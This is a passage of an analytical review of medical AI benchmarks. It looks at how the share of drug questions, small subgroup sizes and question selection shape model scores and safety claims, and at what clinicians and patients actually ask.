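On questions with several right answers, o3 scored 49.2% in pharmacology against an average of 55.1%, and on open-ended questions it scored 68.9 against an average of 82.2. In PersianMedQA, by contrast, most models scored highest on pharmacology. Adding drug questions could therefore raise a score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

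McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Asking the Right Questions*, found an even larger gap between specialties, but on a different kind of task. Specialists at Stanford had written templates listing what a family doctor should include when asking for advice about a patient, such as symptoms, medicines and test results. The researchers gave models a specialty and a condition, asked them to write the template, and measured how many of the specialists' items appeared in it:

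| Specialty | Specialists' items covered |
|---|---|
| Nephrology (kidneys) | 97.4% |
| Endocrinology | 95.4% |
| Infectious disease | 93.9% |
| Cardiology | 93.1% |
| Sleep medicine | 73.1% |
| Pain medicine | 68.2% |
| Psychiatry | 61.5% |
| LGBTQ+ medicine | 61.4% |

McCoy and colleagues think models do better in specialties that rely on laboratory results than in those that depend on a patient's story. This is plausible, but they had only 125 test templates for 20 specialties, or about six each. A small number of specialists wrote the originals, so a model could lose marks for leaving out one doctor's preference. The 61.5% here is the share of a list that was covered, so it isn't comparable with o3's 59.9% in MediQAl, which is the share of questions answered correctly. Still, both studies found psychiatry to be a weak area. MedMCQA's test set has only six psychiatry questions, so a model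 could miss them all and lose just 0.1 points.

### Few questions, or harder ones

A score gap between subjects is less reliable when it is based on few questions. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports uncertainty ranges with its results, and they are wide for small groups. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which tests models on cases outside standard guidelines, reports accuracy for 11 fields, but some groups are very small.

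The table gives the same kind of range, a 95% confidence interval, for several results. The counts for *When Cases Get Rare* and MediQAl were calculated from the percentages.

| Result | Count | Percentage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, cytology (MediQAl) | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 3–56% |
| Mistral Large, one group of women's health cases | 9 of 12 | 75.0% | 47–91% |
| GPT-5.2, obstetrics and gynaecology (*When Cases Get Rare*) | 8 of 11 | 72.7% | 43–90% |
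| GPT-5.2, neurology (*When Cases Get Rare*) | 4 of 17 | 23.5% | 10–47% |
| o3, psychiatry (MediQAl) | 85 of 142 | 59.9% | 52–68% |
| o3, dermatology (MediQAl) | 104 of 125 | 83.2% | 76–89% |

The gap between o3's results in psychiatry and dermatology is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2's gap between obstetrics and neurology is twice as big, at 49 points, but less certain. The ranges for these two fields overlap slightly, and the fields were the model's best and worst of 11, so chance has probably exaggerated the difference.

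A model's score on a subject with very few questions can be misleading. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on MediQAl's six single-answer cytology (study of cells) questions, with three correct. It got 12.6% of all the single-answer questions right, which is worse than guessing among five options.

Testing more models doesn't solve this problem. All nine models in *When Cases Get Rare* scored 35.3% or less on neurology, but they answered the same 17 questions. Their agreement is good evidence that those questions are hard, but not that neurology questions in general are. Neurology was also the hardest specialty for most models in the women's health benchmark, yet o3 got 80.8% of MediQAl's single-answer neurology questions right, well above its average.

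Question selection can also make some subjects harder than others. For its multiple-choice test sets, MediQAl kept only questions that three small models all got wrong. Suppose a subject has 100 questions, and the filter removes 80 easy ones that a stronger model would also get right. If that model answers 12 of the remaining 20 correctly, it scores 60% on the test, although it would score 92% on the original questions. In another subject with 100 questions, the filter might remove 40 that the model would get right and leave 60, of which the model answers 45 correctly. It then scores 75% on the test but would score only 85% on the original questions, so the filter reverses the order of the two subjects.

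For the same reason, a model's accuracy on a benchmark's drug questions depends on the type of question as well as how well the model knows drugs. The gap between indications and contraindications in *MHGraphBench* showed this.

### Scores near the ceiling

The subject mix has little effect on a model's score if the model is close to the maximum in every subject. If its accuracy is between 94% and 99% in each one, even switching between two mixes with a distance of 0.55 changes its score by at most 2.75 points. The strongest models may well be in this position on questions like MedQA's.

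A model can have a high average score and still be weak in one subject. If one subject had 127 of MedQA's 1,273 questions and all 40 of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors fell there, the model's accuracy in that subject would be only 68.5%. On a test where that subject had 65% of the questions, the model's overall score would drop from 96.9% to about 79.5%. If the error rate were the same in every subject, which is much closer to what one would expect, the score wouldn't change.

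The subject mix could affect scores more on MedMCQA. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. If 32% of the MedMCQA questions were on dentistry, as in the 500-question sample described earlier, and the models got 94.7% of the others right, an accuracy of about 61% in dentistry would explain the whole gap. That is possible, especially as LiveMedBench found dentistry to be a weak area. But MedMCQA's short factual questions differ from MedQA's patient cases in other ways, which could explain the gap just as well.

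Smaller models score further below the maximum. All fourteen models did worse on MedBullets, a newer set of cases written for USMLE preparation, than on MedQA. The larger models lost an average of 7.7 points and the smaller ones 12.3. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers therefore has more reason to check the subject mix than someone choosing between the two highest-scoring models.

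Without answer options, the models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested got about half of the questions wrong. Even models that do almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions could therefore score very differently from one subject to another in this format.

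## What a drug-heavy test can and cannot show about safety

Suppose a model makes almost no errors on a benchmark made up mostly of drug questions, and its developer concludes that it is safe for medical advice in general. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The model does equally well on drug questions that the benchmark leaves out.
- It does equally well in the rest of medicine.
- Its few errors are not especially dangerous ones.
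- It can apply what it knows to a real patient, whose record may be long, incomplete or misleading.

A model's score on a large and varied set of drug questions can support the assumption that it would perform similarly on other drug questions. The score gives no direct evidence about the rest of medicine, and accuracy alone shows little about how dangerous the model's errors are or how it would handle a real patient.

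### Which harms a drug question can detect

Medical advice can hurt people in many ways, and only some of them involve a medicine:

| Kind of harm | Example | Can a drug question detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, interaction or contraindicated drug | Recommending clarithromycin to someone who takes simvastatin | Yes |
| Missed diagnosis | Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion | No, unless a drug caused the illness |
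| Failure to send someone to emergency care | Telling a person with a sudden, severe headache to wait until Monday | Rarely, for example after an overdose |
| Poor response to suicidal thoughts | Giving sleep tips to someone who has hinted at suicide | No |
| Bad advice in pregnancy | Missing the signs of dangerously high blood pressure | Only if the danger comes from a drug |
| Bad advice about a child | Missing the signs of sepsis in a feverish baby | Only if the danger comes from a drug |

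A drug question usually includes the diagnosis. For example, "Which antibiotic should a patient with bacterial meningitis receive first?" tests whether the model knows the right drug, but not whether it would suspect meningitis in a teenager with a headache and a stiff neck, or tell the parents to call an ambulance.

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how much of the danger is unrelated to drugs. Its benchmark, CSEDB, has 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 hospital departments. A committee of clinicians and technical specialists agreed on 17 kinds of safety failure and weighted each from 1 to 5, where 5 means an immediate threat to life.

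Eight of the 17 failures are clearly about medicines, including lethal interactions, dose errors and ignored allergies, and they account for 35 of the 69 points of weight, or 51%. Four of the nine failures with the maximum weight are not mainly about prescribing: missed emergencies, fatal misdiagnosis, missed suicide risk and bad advice about poisoning. By these experts' judgement, a flawless test about drugs would leave about half of the danger unexamined. The weights reflect how bad each failure would be, not how often it happens.

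### What drug tests do establish

Tests devoted to drugs can be demanding. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations. In 1,063, the patient has a condition that rules out a particular drug, and in the other 1,380, the danger is an interaction between two drugs. The model reads the conversation and chooses among three medicines: one that is suitable, one that treats the complaint but is unsafe for this patient, and one that is unrelated to the complaint.

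The eight models averaged 44.2% on contraindications and 28.2% on interactions. Guessing would give about 33%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59.3% and 38.1%.

The models most likely scored below chance because they chose the drug that fits the complaint and overlooked the interaction. Errors in the answer key may also have contributed. A program picked the "suitable" drug by checking that the database didn't list the relevant danger for it, so an unsafe drug could be marked correct if the database had a gap. GPT-4, not a doctor, rated the quality of the cases. The models are also old, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

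RxSafeBench reports results for 12 departments. Judging by the percentages, about 200 of the cases come from psychiatry. But all of these test the choice of medicine, so they can't show whether a model would ask a depressed patient about suicide.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?*, built ChiDrug, a Chinese medication benchmark with 5,243 questions in six datasets. They started from the official leaflets for about 8,000 drugs and had a language model write most of the questions. Three other models checked them, and licensed doctors then examined the datasets. The averages below are for the eight closed models in the paper:

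| Dataset | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of action | 773 | 92% |
| Indication | 705 | 73% |
| Dosage and administration | 651 | 68% |
| Contraindicated population | 659 | 66% |
| Medication recommendation | 838 | 58% |
| Drug interaction | 1,617 | 55% |

The models answered questions about how drugs work much more accurately than questions about which drug to give or which drugs should not be combined. They would score about 92% on a benchmark made only of mechanism questions and 55% on one made only of interaction questions, even though both benchmarks would be entirely pharmacology.

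Some of the gap may come from the question format. The interaction questions require a risk level (high, medium or low), while the others offer lists of options. One open model scored 3% on contraindicated populations, far below what guessing among a few options would normally yield, so trouble with the answer format probably lowered some scores. XiaoYi, a model from the researchers' own company, had the highest average, 73.5%.

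Drug-heavy tests can show that a model is unsafe with drugs. A model that picks the dangerous option in hundreds of simulated consultations shouldn't advise on prescriptions, however well it does elsewhere. A high score is also useful evidence for a narrow claim, such as that the model recognises the drug interactions listed in a given set of leaflets.

### Benefits are easier than dangers

Even within pharmacology, the choice of facts can make a model look better than it is. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, November 2026) compared how often ordinary texts mention what a drug treats and who must avoid it. It used three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG. Comparing facts about the same drug kept famous drugs, which have longer articles, from distorting the result.

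| Source | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Either of the two | 29.0% | 15.9% |

For the 472 drugs with an official US label, the labels named nearly equal shares of the indications (23.7%) and contraindications (22.9%). Both percentages are low partly because PrimeKG often lists very specific forms of a disease when a text names only the general one.

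Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% to 49.8%. On contraindications it rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%. The largest model's score on a drug-only test would therefore depend heavily on the balance between the two:

90% indications: 0.90 × 49.8% + 0.10 × 27.2% ≈ 47.5%

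10% indications: 0.10 × 49.8% + 0.90 × 27.2% ≈ 29.5%

Missing text is probably only part of the explanation. Even when Wikipedia mentioned the fact, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right but only 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles put a drug's uses at the top and bury its warnings in long lists. They acknowledge that they found a correlation and didn't trace what text the models were trained on.

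They tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. In *ChiDrug*, much larger models scored 73% on indications and 66% on contraindicated populations, a far narrower gap. The fifteen models in *MHGraphBench* had a gap of 23 points on similar facts from PrimeKG. The gap is consistently in the same direction, but its size depends on the models and the questions.

An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. When Rayeed and colleagues added the option "Not enough information to tell", Granite-3.1-8B chose it for 67.5% of the contraindication questions. OLMo-2-7B rarely chose it and answered 64.0% of the questions wrongly. Granite's accuracy was lower (12.8% against 33.0%), but a patient would usually be safer with a model that abstains than with one that names the wrong condition.

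### Drug knowledge in real patients

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drug knowledge carries over to real records. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then marked its answers.

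The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients without problems. Scored as yes-or-no answers, these results are 95.7% accurate.

The model did much worse when the clinician looked at the details. It found exactly the right problems in 121 of the 206 patients and proposed a fully correct response for 71 of those 121. Adding the 59 correctly cleared patients gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

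Normand and colleagues counted 178 separate failures. Only 25 of them (14%) were factual errors, such as describing a brand of heart medicine as an opioid. The other 153 were failures to fit the facts to the situation:

| Failure | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Stopping methotrexate without consulting the specialist who started it |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
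| Misunderstanding how care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

The model got the ramipril case wrong even though its instructions included the fact that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose. A multiple-choice question about ramipril's dose range would not have revealed this failure to apply information the model had been given.

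The clinician estimated that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, and 43.5% only mild harm, if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure, an instruction to stop verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

Only one clinician judged the records, and did so while seeing the model's answers, so the agreement is probably too high. Over ten runs per patient, patients the model had first cleared stayed cleared only 62.9% of the time. The records also lacked doctors' free-text notes, and the instructions pushed the model to be decisive, which may have made it overconfident. A newer model with full notes might do considerably better. But the study is good evidence that a model can have most of the relevant pharmacological knowledge and still give the wrong advice in half of its reviews.

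### Whether safety with drugs predicts safety elsewhere

CSEDB allows a direct comparison, because it scores the same models on drug failures and on other failures. An earlier version of the paper, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), lists six models' scores on each of the 17 safety measures, where 1 is perfect. The table averages them using the committee's weights:

| Model | Eight drug measures | Nine other measures | Missed suicide risk |
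|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| o3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The two averages are close. A model's drug score alone would have predicted its average on the other measures to within about six points. This is the best argument for treating a drug test as a sign of general safety.

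A drug-heavy test is a much less reliable guide to any particular harm. Qwen3-235B scored 17 points lower on suicide risk than its drug average, and Gemini scored 12 points lower than its own. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.93 on high-risk medicines for children but 0.54 on following proper standards for examinations and procedures. Its safety scores were also lower in obstetrics and psychiatry than in some surgical departments.

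The close match between the two averages may partly come from the marking. DeepSeek-R1 marked all the answers, including its own, and any bias for or against a model's style would raise or lower both averages together. Claude's scores are so low that a technical fault seems more likely than a real lack of medical knowledge. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, so an outside team should confirm MedGPT's lead before anyone relies on it.

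CSEDB's questions also cover drugs and other subjects in similar, open-ended formats. A multiple-choice drug benchmark differs from a conversation about suicide in both subject and format, so its score would probably be a weaker guide to how safely a model handles such a conversation.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, selected 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which family doctors had asked Stanford specialists for advice. They altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Three doctors rated every plausible action in each case, 4,249 actions in all, including tests, medicines, referrals and advice to the patient. Recommending a harmful action and failing to recommend a necessary one both counted as errors.

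Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, responses had the potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

A multiple-choice drug question can't detect whether a model would leave out a necessary step, because the options already list what to consider. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced skin cancer has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether treatment can continue. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medicines to prevent another reaction. An exam question could test the decision about the next dose, but it probably wouldn't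 show whether a model had failed to recommend the referral.

The omission figure may be somewhat too high. The automatic marker often counted an action as missing when the model's answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved follow-up and counselling, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also left out each type of action in turn, including medicines, and recalculated the scores. The models' rankings stayed broadly the same. As in CSEDB, a model that was relatively good in one area tended to be relatively good in others. But a ranking only compares the models' safety with each other, so the top-ranked model can still be too dangerous to use.

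NOHARM covers ten specialties: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious disease, kidney medicine, lung medicine and neurology. It leaves out psychiatry, obstetrics and paediatrics, so it can't fill three of the largest gaps in a drug-heavy test.

### Accuracy and danger

Wrong answers to medical questions range from harmless to potentially fatal. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled every option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause real harm, and a second radiologist independently did the same.

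Without outside information, 34 open models averaged 73.5% accuracy. They chose a high-risk wrong answer 12.0% of the time, so nearly half of their errors were potentially harmful.

The team then let the models use passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. A simple search raised accuracy to 76.0% and cut high-risk errors to 9.6%. A multi-step search raised accuracy to 78.1%, but high-risk errors were slightly more common, at 10.3%. Someone choosing between the two searches by accuracy alone would have picked the one that produced more high-risk errors.

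The high-risk errors also clustered in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for between a third and three fifths of all high-risk errors. A benchmark without them would have made every model look much safer.

RadSaFE-200 covers only text-based radiology questions, so it can't show how dangerous errors are in other fields. Its method would work well for drugs, though. A benchmark builder could label each wrong option in a prescribing question as harmless, risky or potentially fatal, and report the potentially fatal errors separately.

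### Broad categories with unknown clinical coverage

Some safety benchmarks use broad, non-clinical categories. MedSafetyBench (Han and colleagues, 2024) groups harmful requests by principles of medical ethics, while *MedRiskEval* (2025) groups patients' questions by type of risk. The question set in *MedRiskEval*, PatientSafetyBench, has 466 short queries in five categories. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lists the categories as dangerous advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice, misinformation, and discrimination.

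These categories can show whether a model complies with requests it should refuse or states a diagnosis too confidently. In *MedRiskEval*, medical versions of general models gave less harmful answers on advice, overconfidence and misinformation. Only one of them, Med42, also improved on unlicensed practice and discrimination.

But a set can fill all five categories without covering much of medicine. For example, the queries about dangerous advice could all concern painkillers, and those about misdiagnosis could all concern skin rashes. Even if the 466 queries were spread evenly over the five categories and CSEDB's 26 departments, there would be fewer than four per combination on average. To find out whether such a benchmark covers psychiatry or pregnancy, readers have to count the queries by clinical field as well.

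### Confidence in common and neglected specialties

A model that makes mistakes can still be fairly safe if it signals when it is unsure, because a doctor can then check those answers. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) examined whether such signals work equally well across specialties. It tested ten open models on 870 questions from six common specialties, including cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 from five fields that benchmarks usually neglect, such as clinical psychology and occupational therapy.

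Their most successful method was to ask the same question ten times and see how much the answers varied. They measured the variation as entropy:

entropy = −(sum of share × ln(share))

If nine answers are B and one is C, the entropy is about 0.33. If five are B and five are C, it is 0.69, a sign of greater uncertainty in the model's answers.

A good confidence signal should separate right answers from wrong ones and be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Testoni and Calixto found that both qualities varied by specialty, and that a more accurate model wasn't always better calibrated. In paediatrics, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 answered about 89% of questions correctly, compared with 85% for Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama was better calibrated.

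The neglected fields weren't always harder. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93% in clinical psychology, higher than in any of the six common specialties. But in speech and language pathology it scored 31%, and none of the ten models exceeded 35%. Guessing would give 25%. Strong and weak models did almost equally badly, which may point to a faulty answer key.

A confidence threshold based on a drug-heavy benchmark needs separate testing in each field. Suppose a hospital finds that a model is right 98% of the time on drug questions when it gives the same answer ten times out of ten. The hospital can't assume that ten matching answers about a child's rash are just as reliable.

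### How little a perfect score proves about a small subject

Even a model with no errors on a test can have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is *p*, and the questions are a random sample of those it will face, the chance of answering *n* questions in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

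highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 800 drug questions, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/800), or about 0.37%. For ten psychiatry questions, it is about 26%.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 (psychiatry in MedMCQA's test set) | 39% |
| 10 (each specialty in NOHARM) | 26% |
| 80 (the average department in CSEDB) | 3.7% |
| 800 | 0.37% |

A model that makes no errors on the test's 810 questions could still be wrong on 13% of the questions users ask. This would happen if half of those questions were about psychiatry and the model got 26% of them wrong, even if it made no errors on drugs. The developer could still truthfully report a perfect score, which would seem to limit the error rate for the whole test to 0.37%.

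The real uncertainty is often greater, because benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of what patients ask. If dangerous errors cluster in a few unusual situations, as they did in RadSaFE-200, a test that omits those situations could miss the errors entirely. Evidence that a model's performance on drug questions predicts its performance in psychiatry would reduce this uncertainty, but CSEDB's results suggest that such predictions can be quite inaccurate for a specific harm like missed suicide risk.

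The developer would need about 750 psychiatry questions, all answered correctly, to bring the psychiatry limit below 0.4%. Another 800 drug questions would lower the drug limit to 0.19% but leave the psychiatry limit at 26%.

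## Which subject mix a benchmark should have

No subject mix is neutral, so a benchmark's builder has to state its purpose before anyone can judge whether 5%, 35% or 65% is the right share of drug questions. A useful statement of purpose specifies who will ask the questions, in what setting, and what they will do with the answers. "Testing medical knowledge" leaves all of that open, whereas "answering family doctors' questions between appointments" is specific enough for researchers to count how many of those doctors' questions fall under each subject.

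Exam blueprints could set the target mix, but they describe what boards expect of human candidates. The main alternatives are to weight subjects equally or to weight them by the questions clinicians ask, the questions patients ask chatbots, how often conditions turn up in clinics, the burden of disease, or preventable harm. In the available figures, the drug share ranges from under 1% to about three quarters.

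### Equal shares

Giving every subject the same number of questions requires no outside data, and it suits a developer who wants to find a model's weak subjects. But it gives rarely needed subjects as much weight as common ones. With MedMCQA's subject labels, for example, forensic medicine would get as many questions as general medicine.

Pharmacology's share also depends on how the subject list divides medicine. If every subject got the same number of questions, pharmacology would get 9% of them under the 11 disciplines of USMLE Step 1, 5% under the 20 labels used in MedMCQA's test set, and none under the six medical subjects of MMLU.

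Choosing how many questions come from each specialty doesn't determine how many are about drugs. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. US doctors had typed the questions into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. The sampling evened out the specialties, but the shares of questions about drugs, diagnosis and everything else still depended on what the doctors had asked.

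### What clinicians ask

The obvious subject mix for a benchmark of a tool that answers doctors' questions is the mix of questions doctors have. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (1999) collected 1,101 such questions from 103 family doctors in Iowa in 1996 and 1997 for *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care*. A researcher stood in the clinic hallway and wrote down each doctor's questions between patients, including vague doubts the doctor would normally have kept private.

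Drug prescribing was the largest topic, with 19% of the questions. Obstetrics and gynaecology came next with 9%, then adult infectious disease with 8%. The topics mostly matched the problems the doctors saw that day, but prescribing came up more often than expected from those problems, and routine check-ups less often.

Ely and colleagues gave prescribing questions two labels. They coded a question about the dose of amoxicillin for a one-year-old first as prescribing and second as paediatric infectious disease, so it wasn't counted only under a specialty. The 19% may still leave out some drug questions, since one of the coding rules put hormone replacement therapy under obstetrics and gynaecology.

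*Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol et al., 2014), a later review, found a higher share of drug questions. It pooled 11 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians after each patient visit. Of the 7,012 questions, 34% were about drug treatment and 24% were about the possible causes of a symptom, an examination finding or a test result. The 34% is the best single figure for clinicians in general, but the review's searches ended in May 2011, long before doctors could ask a language model.

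The way researchers collect questions affects the subject mix. *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) combined the Iowa questions with 295 from Oregon. The most common type in the combined set was "What is the drug of choice for condition x?", at 11%. The Iowa doctors asked more about the causes of symptoms than the Oregon doctors did, perhaps because the Oregon researchers asked only for questions about "diagnosis or management".

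Invented cases can lead doctors to ask no questions about drugs. In *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings*, paediatricians discussing hypothetical patients asked no drug questions, whereas doctors treating real patients at an academic medical centre did. The researchers suggest that hypothetical cases may lack details of treatment. The cases also covered only genetics and infectious disease, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a benchmark builder who asks doctors to write questions about imagined patients could easily end up with too few drug questions.

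The right share of pharmacology questions also varies by specialty. *Evaluation of an electronic consultation service in psychiatry for primary care providers* sorted 169 requests for a psychiatrist's advice by topic. Of these, 75.7% were about drug treatment and 10.1% were about diagnosis. Among the requests about depression, 88.2% were about drug treatment.

Studies of AI tools suggest that doctors still ask a lot about drugs. Feng and colleagues used language models and human reviewers to sort doctors' questions into 11 themes, and "Therapeutics and Toxicity" was the largest. In the random sample of 20 questions they list, seven (35%, 95% confidence interval 18% to 57%) are about drugs, including whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy and whether semaglutide is associated with a particular eye disease. In *MedArena* (2026), which compares models on clinicians' own queries,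 about a third of the queries concerned treatment and guidelines, a category that also includes non-drug treatments.

Such figures can easily mislead. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a small trial of a clinical assistant, participants ticked "medication details" in 36 of 90 diary entries, or 40%. But because they could tick several categories per entry, medication details made up less than 15% of all ticks.

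Doctors don't ask about problems they don't notice. A doctor who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion may ask about the dose of an antacid, and the log will record a drug question. Logs from AI tools have further gaps. Trip Database's *What clinicians are really trying to find out* (2026), which draws on about 19,000 questions to the company's AskTrip service, warns that a log reflects who uses the system, what the interface encourages and what people feel comfortable asking.

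### What patients ask chatbots

A benchmark for a public chatbot should reflect the questions the public asks rather than those doctors ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. Many of their messages have little to do with medical knowledge, including between 1.6 and 1.9 million a week about health insurance.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. A language model sorted over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. General health information made up 40.7% of them, questions about the user's symptoms or test results 10.9%, and questions about managing a condition 8.0%.

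The study doesn't report a total for drugs, but it lists the five largest topics within each of these groups. Three of those topics concern medicines or treatments:

| Group | Share of conversations | Topic | Share of group | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 40.7% | How treatments, medicines or procedures work | 18.8% | 7.7% |
| Symptoms | 10.9% | Medication safety, side effects and interactions | 6.8% | 0.7% |
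| Managing a condition | 8.0% | Medicines, supplements and treatments | 18.5% | 1.5% |

Together they make up about 10% of conversations. That figure includes some questions about procedures and supplements and misses drug questions filed under other topics, so the true share of drug questions could be higher or lower. It would have to be more than three times as high to match the 34% for clinicians.

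The mix also differs between countries. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2% of the conversations in Brazil but 1.8% in Nigeria. The donors were paid members of a crowdsourcing site, so they may not represent their countries.

A frequency-based mix can give too little weight to the riskiest questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. It rated 8–12% of conversations about general information as high-risk, compared with 33–48% of those about symptoms and conditions. Using round numbers within their ranges, 1,000 conversations might include 350 about general information, with 35 high-risk, and 300 about symptoms and conditions, with 120 high-risk. Although the ratings came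 from a model rather than a clinician and measure risk rather than actual harm, the gap is large.

Chatbot logs also underrepresent people who rarely use chatbots. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 1,212 questions that patients asked doctors on K Health, an online medical service. The questions cover 172 conditions, but under 4% of the users were over 60. Older people tend to take more medicines, so a log like this could easily understate the need for advice about interactions. The benchmark also includes only questions that make sense without the patient's history, which often matters in choosing a drug.

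### How often conditions are seen, and how much illness they cause

A builder could instead use visit records to match the subject mix to the conditions that patients bring to a clinic. The resulting score would measure how well a model handles everyday cases. But visit records usually list diagnoses, so they contain little about drugs. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), side effects and reactions to medicines made up 0.30% of new urgent-care visits, though many of the other visits presumably ended with a prescription.

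Getting from a list of conditions to a drug share takes a second step:

drug share = sum over conditions of (condition's share × share of its questions that concern drugs)

For example, if depression made up 10% of the target mix and 88.2% of depression questions were about drugs, as in the psychiatry consultations, depression alone would add 8.8 percentage points to the share of questions about drugs.

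The same formula works with burden of disease, which measures how much healthy life each condition costs a population. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with illness, weighted by severity

This target gives more weight to serious and long-lasting conditions than a count of visits does, and suits a benchmark about a population's health needs. It gives too little weight to conditions that are rare but urgent. A twisted testicle adds almost nothing to national burden, yet the patient can lose the testicle if treatment is delayed by a few hours. Burden also includes illness that no advice could prevent.

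### The Kenyan vignettes

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on local practice in Kenya. The team had 145 nurses in three counties write 7,606 short cases based on their work, and kept 5,107 after removing unsuitable cases and those with poor or incomplete answers from clinicians.

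The team then selected up to 46 cases from each of 12 categories, including child health, mental health, palliative care and emergency care after gender-based violence. Ten categories supplied 46 each. Critical care had only 29 cases and palliative care only 18, so the team used all of them, bringing the total across the 12 categories to 507.

The cases came from local practice, but subjects have much more equal shares in the final test than in the full pool. Critical care rose from 0.6% of the pool to 5.7% of the test. The higher share is a poor estimate of how often nurses see such cases, but it is sensible for a test that should cover dangerous situations. Even the full pool is only a rough guide to frequency, because nurses writing cases in a workshop may choose memorable patients over typical ones.

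Mwaniki and colleagues don't report the share of questions about drugs, and none of the 12 categories is pharmacology. Local cases can still improve a benchmark's drug questions. They point out that a drug may be the right treatment in principle, but recommending it is useless if a rural clinic doesn't stock it. They also acknowledge that the cases may not represent the work of community health workers, who are often the intended users of such tools.

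### Preventable harm

If a score is supposed to support a safety claim, the best target is the harm that good advice could prevent. A builder can estimate each situation's weight as follows:

weight = how often it arises × chance of a wrong answer × severity of the result

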